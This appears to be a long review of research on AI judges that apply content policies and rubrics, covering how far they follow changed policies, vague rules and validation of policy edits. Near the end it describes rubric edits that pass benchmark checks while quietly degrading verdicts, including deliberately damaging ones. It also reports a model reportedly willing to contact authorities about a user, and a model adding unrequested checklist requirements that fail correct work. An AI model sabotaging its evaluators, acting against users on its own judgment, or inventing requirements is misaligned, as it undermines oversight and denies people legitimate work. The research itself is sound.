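Alloula and colleagues suspected that safety training had given the judges fixed ideas of what "safe" and "unsafe" mean, so they rewrote the task as a plain sorting exercise, with the labels 1 and 2 and no mention of safety. Accuracy hardly changed under the base policy. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before under the two variants, but still too few.

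More flips usually brought better verdicts. Neutral labels improved balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the datasets and variants, with the largest gain from 57.5% to 68.1%. In one of the other two, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing. The neutral prompt also gave the correct label for each kind of content, topic by topic, while the safety prompt defined levels of severity and left the judge to work out the label. Some of the improvement may come from the neutral prompt's clearer instructions.

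A deliberately absurd policy gives clearer evidence that prior training is what prevents judges from following a changed definition. The policy classified any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. On a set of texts about sports and school subjects, most judges were more than 95% accurate, so they can apply a new definition of "unsafe" when it has nothing to do with real harms. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model did much worse.

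The researchers then applied the ball-sports policy to the multilingual requests. None mentions sport, so all are safe under this policy, including the truly harmful ones. Most judges labelled them all safe, but the Claude models, Nemotron and Tiny Aya (the three-billion-parameter model) still flagged more than 15%. Developers may want a model to resist strange instructions about harmful material, but the same resistance makes it a poor judge for a business whose policy differs from the developer's.

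### Deleting and shuffling rules

Removing a rule also changes a policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took items that violated at least one rule on a list and deleted only the rules each item violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, made the correct change on 64% of items, and a version that reasons before answering did so on 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply custom policies, did so on only 36%.

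The 64% may overstate how often Qwen3-4B responded to the deletion. Its F1 score with the full policy was only 27%, because it missed most violations. If the 64% includes items it had already called safe, then part of that figure comes from the model's tendency to answer "safe" rather than from the deletion.

When Li and colleagues removed the entire list, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. Alloula and colleagues found that removing the policy made almost no difference. The results probably differ because the rules were of different kinds. Developers train their models extensively on topics such as self-harm and hate, so the judges in the second study could reach the usual verdict without a policy. Without one, a model is less likely to flag content that breaks only a customer's own rule.

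Shuffling a list of rules should not change a judge's verdicts if no rule takes priority over another. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules, the verdict on an item stayed the same 89% of the time for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, 87% for DynaGuard-8B, 80% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B and 66% for another guard model, GuardReasoner-3B. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while GuardReasoner's rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. These figures don't subtract changes that would have occurred on a rerun with the rules in the same order. Such changes are unlikely to matter much for the ordinary Qwen3-4B, since its accuracy barely varied across reruns with different random settings.

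DynaGuard kept its verdict when the relevant rule was removed, and lost accuracy when the rules were only reordered. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training had eroded its ability to reason about policies. One guard model is limited evidence for that conclusion, and this one competes with their own. There is better evidence that reasoning before answering helps, because the advantage appeared in both tests on two versions of the same small model.

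### Reversing a rubric

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a more drastic change, reversing the criterion. It used HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI in which clinicians wrote the criteria for scoring a chatbot's answers. A language model wrote a reversed version of one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same answer under both versions. Its verdicts did not follow the reversal in 83.2% of cases for answers by Google's Gemma and 67.8% for answers by Meta's Llama.

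In nearly all of these failures, the judge decided that the answer violated both the criterion and its reverse. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. The judge found both satisfied in only 0.8% of the Gemma cases and 3.1% of the Llama cases.

Some of the double violations may be correct, depending on how the criterion was reversed. If the reverse of "advises the patient to see a doctor" is "does not advise the patient to see a doctor", every answer satisfies exactly one of the two. If the reverse is "advises the patient against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The hand check confirmed that the intended meaning was reversed, but either kind of reversal could pass it.

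The wording of the reversed criteria may also have pushed the judge towards "violation". Reversing a criterion often adds a "not", and in a separate analysis, Bagaria and colleagues found that words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that had led to failing verdicts. That finding is only a correlation, and criteria with such words may simply be harder to satisfy.

The judge was also weak in general. A companion test kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25% for both. A judge that often can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion will also fail when the criterion is reversed, even if it takes the new wording into account. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, so these percentages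 are a poor guide to current frontier models.

### The same image under different policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark on which a judge can't do well by giving each image the same verdict under every policy. It combines 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. The policies suit different settings, such as social media, a family service, a medical archive or a lingerie shop. A photograph of someone in a bikini is acceptable under the social media policy but not under the family one. All but three of the images are acceptable in some test cases and unacceptable in others.

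To label the cases, three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or had a medical context. A majority vote settled disagreements, and fixed rules turned the facts into a decision for each policy. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels matched them about 89% of the time, so humans can do the task.

The researchers group test cases by image and type of risk, then pair up the cases in each group that have opposite correct answers. A judge gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. With *G* as the set of groups, the Policy Shift Score (PSS) is:

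$$\text{PSS}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both verdicts right}}{\text{all pairs in } g}$$

A judge that always gives an image the same verdict scores zero. A judge that tossed a coin between "block" and "pass" would get both sides right 25% of the time, before any penalty for naming the wrong type of violation. The table gives percentages.

| Judge | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
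|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Although GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly better F1 score than GPT-5.4, it almost never gets both sides of a pair right. It can find risky images, but it gives the same answer when the policy allows them. Larger models do better, with Qwen2.5-VL scoring 4.8% at seven billion parameters and 27.4% at 72 billion. Reasoning also raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6% to 29.8%, but it increased the time per decision from a tenth of a second to about 13 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, a small model that Song and colleagues trained for this purpose, had the best result.

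A judge may score low because it missed a detail in the image rather than because it disregarded the policy. The models had more trouble with privacy, brands, regulated goods and text inside images than with nudity and violence, where details matter less.

### Why judges follow some changes and not others

These results seem to conflict with the strict-to-lenient test, in which Weng and colleagues saw many verdicts flip, almost all in the expected direction. However, the judge had to do different things in the two kinds of test.

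Switching from the strict to the lenient policy relaxed all six categories at once and reversed the instruction for cases of doubt. The strict policy classified sharing user data as unsafe if the user had not explicitly authorised the recipient. The lenient policy required either significant harm or clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient. Neither policy required the judge to accept plainly harmful conduct, whereas Alloula and colleagues' first variant classifies even encouragement of self-harm as safe. Li and colleagues deleted entries from a list without giving the judge any new instruction.

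The judges followed Alloula and colleagues' other variant poorly, which is harder to explain because it also moves the threshold in a single direction. However, it requires them to label harmless information unsafe, and it has no instruction about cases of doubt.

The tests also measure success differently. Alloula and colleagues knew how many verdicts should change, but the strict-to-lenient test had no such target. A judge could therefore look responsive in the strict-to-lenient test while changing too many verdicts, and look unresponsive in the other test because it changed too few.

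The items being judged may also matter. Many of the agent logs were borderline, and the criteria for judging them, such as whether the user had verified a consequential action, left room for interpretation. Alloula and colleagues used short requests on topics that are common in safety training.

Some of the difference comes from the models. The deletion and reversal tests used models of at most eight billion parameters, so their results may not apply to a frontier judge such as GPT-5.6-sol, which followed the strict-to-lenient switch. Claude models were relatively hard to steer in all three studies that included them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the fewest strict-to-lenient flips, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the least steerable of the 13 judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored well below GPT-5.4 on images. Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent, with the second-fewest strict-to-lenient flips but the best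 score of any general model on images.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how one judge can disregard a reversed rule and yet react to a synonym. It is only an illustration, and nobody measured the numbers in it. Let the verdict depend on the sum of three terms:

$$\ell = a + r + w, \qquad p(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

The prior *a* is the judge's learned tendency to call this item a violation. The policy's pull *r* is positive for a rule that forbids the item and negative for one that allows it. The wording effect *w* is a small shift caused by phrasing that doesn't change the rule. The judge returns "violation" when the total $\ell$ is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 50%. Alloula and colleagues similarly describe judging as a prior from safety training that the stated policy can revise, but they don't include a wording effect.

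The same judge assesses two posts from the writers' forum:

| Post and policy | Prior | Pull | Wording | Total | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot", insults forbidden | +4.0 | +1.5 | 0 | +5.5 | 99.6% | violation |
| "You are an idiot", insults allowed | +4.0 | −1.5 | 0 | +2.5 | 92.4% | violation |
| "Only a lazy writer would end a story like this", insults forbidden | −1.4 | +1.5 | 0 | +0.1 | 52.5% | violation |
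| The same post and rule, with a synonym | −1.4 | +1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 45.0% | no violation |

Reversing the rule moves the first total by 3.0, ten times as much as the synonym moves the second, but only the synonym flips the verdict. The reversal lowers the judge's probability of a violation from 99.6% to 92.4%, a change that does not show up in a count of flips. If the forum allowed insults, the total for the second post would be −2.9 and the judge would follow the new rule.

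Neutral labels would work by weakening the prior. If the prior for "You are an idiot" fell from 4.0 to 1.0, allowing insults would bring the total to −0.5 and flip the verdict. Deleting the ban would only reduce the pull to zero, leaving the total at +1.0 and the verdict unchanged. By the same logic, a policy about ball sports is easy to follow because the judge has no strong prior about them.

### Evidence that fits the illustration poorly

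If small wording effects matter only near the threshold, equivalent rewording should mostly flip ambiguous cases. Weng and colleagues found almost as many excess flips on clear cases as on ambiguous ones. The threshold explanation could still hold if the cases that are close for a model differ from those that people disagree about. One of the clear cases was the agent's correct refusal, which a judge relabelled "safe" once the exception moved, even though the exception was irrelevant to that case. All three runs of the original prompt had returned "unsafe", but that doesn't prove the verdict was far from the threshold, because at temperature zero a judge will usually repeat even a verdict to which it assigns a 52% probability.

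A simple sum doesn't explain DynaGuard's behaviour as well. With no policy, it called almost everything safe, which suggests a low prior for calling those items unsafe. But when only the violated rule was missing, it still called most of them unsafe, although none of the remaining rules applied. Perhaps it matched the items to a similar rule, or perhaps having any list of rules made "unsafe" more likely.

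On images, many models had higher accuracy and F1 scores for nudity and violence than for privacy or brands. This also goes against the prediction, because safety training probably gives models their strongest priors about nudity and violence, which should make permissive policies on those subjects the hardest to follow. However, both scores also depend on how well a model recognizes what is in the picture, so they don't isolate the effect of the policy.

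The wording effect isn't always small, either. Reordering the rules changed 20% of Qwen3-4B's verdicts. The sum also has no term for misreading the item, which seems to explain much of what went wrong with the HealthBench judge.

The illustration can also explain almost any result if the priors are chosen after the result is known. A proper test would record the judge's probability for each item with no policy in the prompt, then predict which verdicts a given rule change will flip. Alloula and colleagues' no-policy condition comes closest, but they used it to compare accuracy and did not predict individual verdicts.

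## Vague rules and the range of reasonable readings

In the illustration with invented numbers, a rule either forbade a post or allowed it. When a rule is vague, readers disagree about which it does. Suppose the writers' forum adds a rule that comments must be constructive, and a member posts: "Your second chapter is dull and the ending makes no sense." Someone who goes by the dictionary may say that a constructive comment has to suggest an improvement, and this one doesn't. Someone who goes by the rule's purpose may say that the rule exists to help writers, and that knowing which chapter is dull helps them. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to opposite verdicts.

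An editor has the same latitude, and could plausibly clarify the new rule as "Comments must suggest an improvement", which makes the post a violation, or as "Comments must be about the writing, not the writer", which allows it.

### Fifty-six rules and five judges

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges disagree about what a rule requires. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models. Each judge received one rule and one exchange at a time from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and decided whether the chatbot's reply complied. The five judges were open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The test set had 5,000 exchanges, and the comparison of all 56 rules used 1,000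 of them.

On 20 of the rules, the five judges split in more than half of the exchanges. Splits can be this common even when each judge seldom departs from the usual answer. If each one did so independently 13% of the time, all five would agree in only half of the exchanges. Other splits were far more frequent. The judges disagreed in 94% of exchanges on whether a reply "clearly" recognised a right to universal equality, and in 86% on whether it indicated a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Verdicts decided by coin toss would also split 94% of the time, but the judges were not necessarily guessing, because they would split every time if three of them always passed replies under the equality rule and two always failed them.

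Counting disputes treats a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split alike. He and colleagues therefore also use entropy, which measures how evenly a group of readers divides:

$$H=-\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of readers who return verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, entropy runs from 0 bits, when everyone agrees, to 1 bit, when the group splits down the middle. If nine of twelve readers say that a reply complies and three say that it doesn't, the entropy is:

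$$H=-(0.75\log_2 0.75+0.25\log_2 0.25)\approx 0.31+0.50=0.81$$

A single dissenter among twelve gives an entropy of 0.41 bits. On the equality rule, the entropy of the five judges' verdicts averaged 0.81 bits. A four-to-one split gives only 0.72, so the judges must have split three to two on many of the exchanges.

Entropy does not depend on which side is larger. A nine-to-three split has the same entropy whether the majority chose "complies" or "violates", and a unanimous group has zero entropy even if it is wrong.

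Four of the five most disputed rules require a reply to show something, such as caution or a preference for human control. A reply that repairs a spreadsheet formula neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, so the judge has to decide whether silence is a violation. Some of this vagueness arose because Anthropic wrote the rules for choosing between two replies, as in "choose the response that most supports" some value, and He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single reply. A yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold that a comparison doesn't, and the rules don't contain one. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the constitution worked in training. It is more relevant to platforms, whose judges usually have to give a yes-or-no verdict on one post at a time.

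### Stronger judges and a longer policy

The five judges are small by current standards, and their rules are one sentence long. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three of the leading models of 2025 the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long and detailed document on how OpenAI's models should behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 replies complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and OpenAI's o3 36%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, and the Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

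In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a homeschooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it supplied one. o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories made it less factually accurate. In another case, a chatbot described how a bank might assess loan applications. Claude passed that reply as educational, but o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, so neither judge was consistently stricter. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the text and few to oversight.

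The scenarios were written to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday conversations. Even so, a much longer policy left a lot open to interpretation.

### Telling judges how to read

Courts face the same problem with statutes, and lawyers have developed rules of thumb for reading them, called canons of construction. He and colleagues adapted twelve interpretive strategies from a handbook by the judge Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. Under the "narrow" strategy, the AI judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores any wider purpose. Under the "broad" strategy, it serves the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from the literal text. Another strategy, "negative implication", is to treat anything a list omits as deliberately excluded.

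The researchers kept the rule itself the same, gave all five judges the same strategy, and compared the entropy of their verdicts with and without that strategy. They did this for the five most disputed rules on all 5,000 exchanges. The table gives average entropy in bits.

| Rule (shortened) | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
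| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The best strategy for each rule lowered entropy by between a quarter and a third, but the best strategy differed from rule to rule. The broad strategy worked very well for the rule on assumptions about the user and did nothing for the one on human control. On the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve strategies settled more disagreement than it created in exchanges where the judges had agreed. A platform would have to test strategies on each rule separately, and a good deal of disagreement would still remain.

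Leaving out the instruction on how to read a rule isn't neutral either. When the narrow and broad instructions led a judge to opposite verdicts, its verdict with no instruction usually matched the broad one. Exceptions included the rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions, which most of the judges read narrowly.

A strategy that produces agreement may also produce the wrong verdict. If the forum tells its judges to apply the dictionary meaning of "constructive", they may all remove the post about the dull chapter, but if it tells them to serve the rule's purpose, they may all keep it. Entropy is zero in both cases, even though the verdicts are opposite. Because the strategy can change the verdict, choosing one is part of writing the policy.

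### Rewriting the rule until readings agree

The other remedy is to change the text of the rules. For this experiment, He and colleagues replaced the five judges with one, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it each of the twelve strategies in turn to simulate twelve readers. They chose the five rules on which these readers disagreed most.

In the simpler version, a smaller model receives a rule and three exchanges on which the readers disagreed, and writes ten alternative wordings. The judge applies each wording to a set of difficult exchanges under all twelve strategies. The system keeps the wording with the lowest entropy and repeats the process from that wording until another round barely improves it.

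The second version trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

$$r = 0.8\,(1-\bar{D}) + 0.2\,S$$

$\bar{D}$ is the average entropy under the new wording, and *S* measures how closely the new wording matches the old, character by character. The second term should keep the model's rewording close to the original.

The next table shows the revisions that He and colleagues selected, with average entropy on 5,000 exchanges that played no part in the rewriting.

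| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
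| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the twelve readers dissented on every exchange, the average would be 0.413. An average of 0.033 corresponds to one dissenter on about 8% of exchanges.

These large improvements show only that one model became less sensitive to its reading instructions. Different models may still disagree. Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on the equality rule were among the steadiest across the twelve strategies, with an entropy of about 0.03, yet the five judges disagreed most on that rule. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought, which He and colleagues chose to rewrite, were among those the judges disagreed on least. The researchers did not give the revised rules to the five judges, so it is unknown whether two platforms with different judges would agree more often after such a rewrite.

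### When a duty becomes a ban

The revised rule on torture and slavery also changes what is required. Suppose a user asks how the Roman slave trade worked and gets a factual answer with no moral comment. On a strict reading, the answer breaks the original rule because it does nothing to discourage or oppose slavery, but it complies with the revised rule because it doesn't promote or condone slavery. The same is true of the reply about the spreadsheet. Readers probably agree more under the revised rule because nearly every reply complies with it, however they interpret it.

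If nine of twelve readers found a violation before the change and all twelve found none afterwards, entropy would fall from 0.81 to zero while the majority verdict reversed. He et al. report entropy for the revised rules but not how many verdicts changed, so we can't tell from their figures how often this happened. They mention the torture rule as an example of a shift in meaning, although their text swaps the old and new wordings. The reward for similar spelling does little to prevent such shifts, because "must" and "must not" differ by only a few characters.

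People make this kind of change too. Anthropic's 2023 constitution told the model to prefer the reply that "most discourages and opposes" torture, slavery and cruelty. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an exercise in which members of the American public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The organisers started the voting with example statements, including one adapted from the torture principle, which said that the AI should not endorse such things. The final public constitution tells the model to prefer the reply that "least endorses" them. If one reply describes Roman slavery neutrally and another condemns it, the 2023 wording favours the condemnation, but the public wording gives no reason to choose between them.

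He and colleagues asked seven annotators to compare each original rule with its revisions. The annotators scored a revision 1 if it mostly kept the rule's meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. A majority thought each of the five revisions in the table mostly kept the original meaning. The two revisions about humanity averaged 1.00, while the revised ban on promoting torture averaged 0.43. That average means four or five annotators thought the ban had mostly kept its meaning and one or two thought it had changed significantly.

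Scores for other revisions of the torture rule show that this check is fragile. A majority did not accept a version saying that a reply must not "encourage, condone, or express approval of" torture, though it is almost the same ban. Two of the trained models produced identical revisions, which the annotators scored 1.00 and 0.86. A version that kept the duty, requiring replies to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, also scored 1.00. He and colleagues selected the ban because it had the lowest entropy among the revisions that passed, a criterion that favours a change of meaning whenever the annotators accept it.

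Weng and colleagues applied a stricter, six-part check to their equivalent rewordings. It compared the conduct each version covers, which would probably have caught the switch from a duty to a ban.

The check caught the worst failures. A majority accepted only one of the five revisions from the simpler method. That method turned the rule on long-term risks to humanity's survival into a requirement that every reply include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply meets this requirement, but it has little to do with those risks.

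### The discretion that remains

Even clear rules leave decisions to their readers, because rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much discretion this leaves. They used two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. For each pair, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) judged which answer better fitted each of 21 principles, or whether neither did. The principles came from the example statements in the public constitution exercise.

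If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, there is a consensus, and the annotator should have nothing left to decide. If principles favour different answers, as they did in 15% to 20% of the pairs, the annotator has to rank the principles. If no principle favours either answer, the annotator is free to pick.

The human annotators went against a consensus of the principles 29% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14% of the time in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, since the annotators had never received these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's judgment of what each principle favours. GPT-4o's own choices contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to the same model filling both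 roles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted it 9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 7% in Peking University's.

Buyl and colleagues used the conflicts to infer how each annotator, human or model, ranked the principles. They then calculated the share of principle pairs that two annotators ranked in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o differed from the human annotators on 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. On the other dataset, the figures were 25%, 22% and 16%.

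Human rankings of the principles also depended on the question asked. The second dataset records which answer people preferred overall and, separately, which they considered safer. The rankings inferred from the two sets of choices differed on 32% of pairs, more than any of the three models differed from the overall preferences. Asking for the "better" answer therefore produces a different ranking of the same principles than asking for the "safer" one. If a platform lists its principles without ranking them, the judge and whoever words the task determine the ranking.

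### The case for leaving some rules open

Making every rule precise would not remove this discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles conflict less often but leave more cases that no principle covers. Lawmakers sometimes choose open wording for two reasons, according to He and colleagues. A broad standard can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw. For example, the forum's rule about constructive comments could apply to a flood of automated praise, which a rule against insults would not cover. Open wording also makes agreement easier, because people with different aims can support the same text.

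The public constitution exercise shows how a search for agreement can favour vague rules. A sample of 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful entries, which left 275. They scored each of these by multiplying the shares of agreement in two groups of participants with different opinions. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in both groups.

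This process excluded the submissions that He and colleagues cite as unserious or harmful, such as proposals that the AI should promote "the strong leader" or protect its own existence at all costs. It also excluded a pair of opposing statements about individual liberty and the common good, because the two groups didn't both support them. But it accepted principles under which the model should choose the "most worthwhile" and the "most acceptable" response. Few people would vote against those, since each voter can decide what the words mean. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and still disagree about how to apply it.

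Filtering by agreement also fails to distinguish trolls from people with sincere but unpopular views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from both groups softens this, but the groups had 708 and 386 members, and a small minority within either would still be outvoted.

He and colleagues accept that ambiguity can be useful, but argue that its value depends on the institutions around it. American courts publish their reasons, follow precedent, hear appeals, and can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour. Training a model on a constitution involves no comparable safeguards, so whatever reading the judge adopts goes into the training signal.

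In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post on the research, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest that vague rules might lead to the kind of behavior Anthropic had reported in its Claude Opus model. Anthropic said the model might try to contact the authorities if it concluded that a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking the results of a clinical trial. The 2023 constitution told the model to prefer replies that are less risky for humanity in the long run, and reporting the user fits a broad reading of that rule. This is a conjecture, and the research paper concedes that a causal link is difficult to establish.

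The reply is weaker for content moderation than for training, since many platforms already have human reviewers and an appeals process. Precise rules also have drawbacks in moderation, because users can more easily work around them and a fixed checklist can't anticipate everything. A forum could keep the word "constructive" and use disagreement between readings to decide which posts a person should see. The comment about the dull chapter would then go to a moderator, while the judge handled posts on which every reading led to the same verdict. He and colleagues did not test this use of entropy, and it would miss any post on which every reading led to the same wrong verdict.

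## Policy edits that pass validation and still shift verdicts

A platform that rewrites a vague rule needs to check the new text before using it, usually by running the judge on items people have already labelled and seeing how often its verdicts match the labels. If they match as often as before, the platform approves the edit. But an edit can pass this test and still change many verdicts on other kinds of items.

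### How platforms approve an edit

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version of the procedure. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small "golden set" of examples, and the model labels the same examples without seeing their labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons, clarify the wording and repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) still recommends testing a revised policy on the model before rollout to find definitions that are too broad.

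Pinterest uses a more formal version in a system that estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that every change to a prompt or policy must pass expert review and meet quality thresholds on a golden set. Human reviewers also check a random sample of each day's items. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), a golden set should include edge cases and match the mix of content on the platform.

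Even a representative set can hide a large change. If 5% of posts are of one kind and an edit lowers accuracy on them by 28 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 1.4 points, and a small gain elsewhere can cancel that out.

A narrower test set may not reveal the change at all. Suppose an editor at the writers' forum changes the exception from "harshly criticise one another's writing" to "harshly criticise one another's stories", then tests the new policy on 200 labelled comments from the short-story board. Every verdict stays the same, even though the exception no longer protects harsh criticism on the poetry board.

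Fixing mistakes on the golden set can also cause new ones. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), revising the guidelines for a model that marked disease names in medical texts corrected the targeted errors but produced new false positives, though the analysis covered only ten documents. The labels can also mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling the labels of people who disagree can make a judge appear to match or surpass humans.

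### Rubric-induced preference drift

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call the problem rubric-induced preference drift. Their judge reads a rubric and two answers to the same request, then picks the better answer. Let $A_D(R)$ be the share of pairs in dataset *D* on which the judge, using rubric *R*, picks the same answer as the human annotators. An edit that turns *R* into *R′* causes drift if it meets two conditions:

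$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\text{bench}}(R)-\varepsilon$$

$$A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R)-\tau$$

The benchmark is the labelled data used to approve the edit, and the target is the data the judge will work on afterwards. The tolerance ε is the small loss that the platform accepts on the benchmark, and τ is the loss on the target that counts as drift. The definition doesn't depend on the editor's intentions or the meaning of the edit, so it covers honest mistakes, sabotage and real changes to the rule.

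Ding and colleagues tested four combinations of benchmark and target, two for helpfulness and two for harmlessness. The helpfulness tests used UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot answers, as the benchmark. Their targets were real-world questions and creative-writing requests from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. The harmlessness tests used three public datasets: one from Anthropic, SafeRLHF from Peking University, and RMB. Each test set had 1,000 pairs, and the main judge was Qwen3-14B, a small open model.

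### Edits made without hostile intent

Some of the edits had no harmful aim. "Tuned" rubrics were revised solely to raise accuracy on the benchmark. "Random" rubrics were new drafts that followed general guidelines taken from the original, written without feedback on how well they worked. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

| Target data | Benchmark, original | Benchmark, tuned | Benchmark, random | Target, original | Target, tuned | Target, random |
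|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 72.8 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 57.2 |
| Creative writing | 72.8 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| RMB | 68.6 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 80.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 67.4 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 67.7 |

Benchmark accuracy rose in every case, but target accuracy fell in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the tuned rubric on RMB, which raised target accuracy by 2.4 points.

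Some of these losses are small enough to be noise. A drop of 1.5 points is a net change of 15 pairs in 1,000, which could easily happen by chance if an edit flipped 100 verdicts. Chance is a less likely explanation for the two losses of 4.7 points.

The edits in the table are also not typical. In each setting, the researchers considered up to 30 candidates and, according to their appendix, chose from those that held up on the benchmark the one with the lowest accuracy on a separate sample of target data. The table therefore shows how much harm a well-meant edit can do, and the average edit probably does less. The harm also depends on the judge. With Google's Gemma-3-27B, both the tuned and the random rubric did very slightly better than the original on real-world questions.

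Ding and colleagues produced deliberately damaging edits that lowered target accuracy by up to 9.5 points for helpfulness and 27.9 points for harmlessness, with little or no loss on the benchmark.

### When a model tidies the rules

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about routine revision because it did not pick out the worst results. In its experiment, an AI agent inspected simulated cloud systems and reported security weaknesses, and a judge graded each report against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A report passed only if every answer was "yes".

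The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review hand-written checklists for ambiguities and gaps. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The model had added requirements that were not part of the task, mostly that a report should explain how to fix the weaknesses. Even mild additions lower the pass rate substantially, because a report must pass every question. If ten questions each independently fail 5% of correct reports, only about 60% of correct reports will pass.

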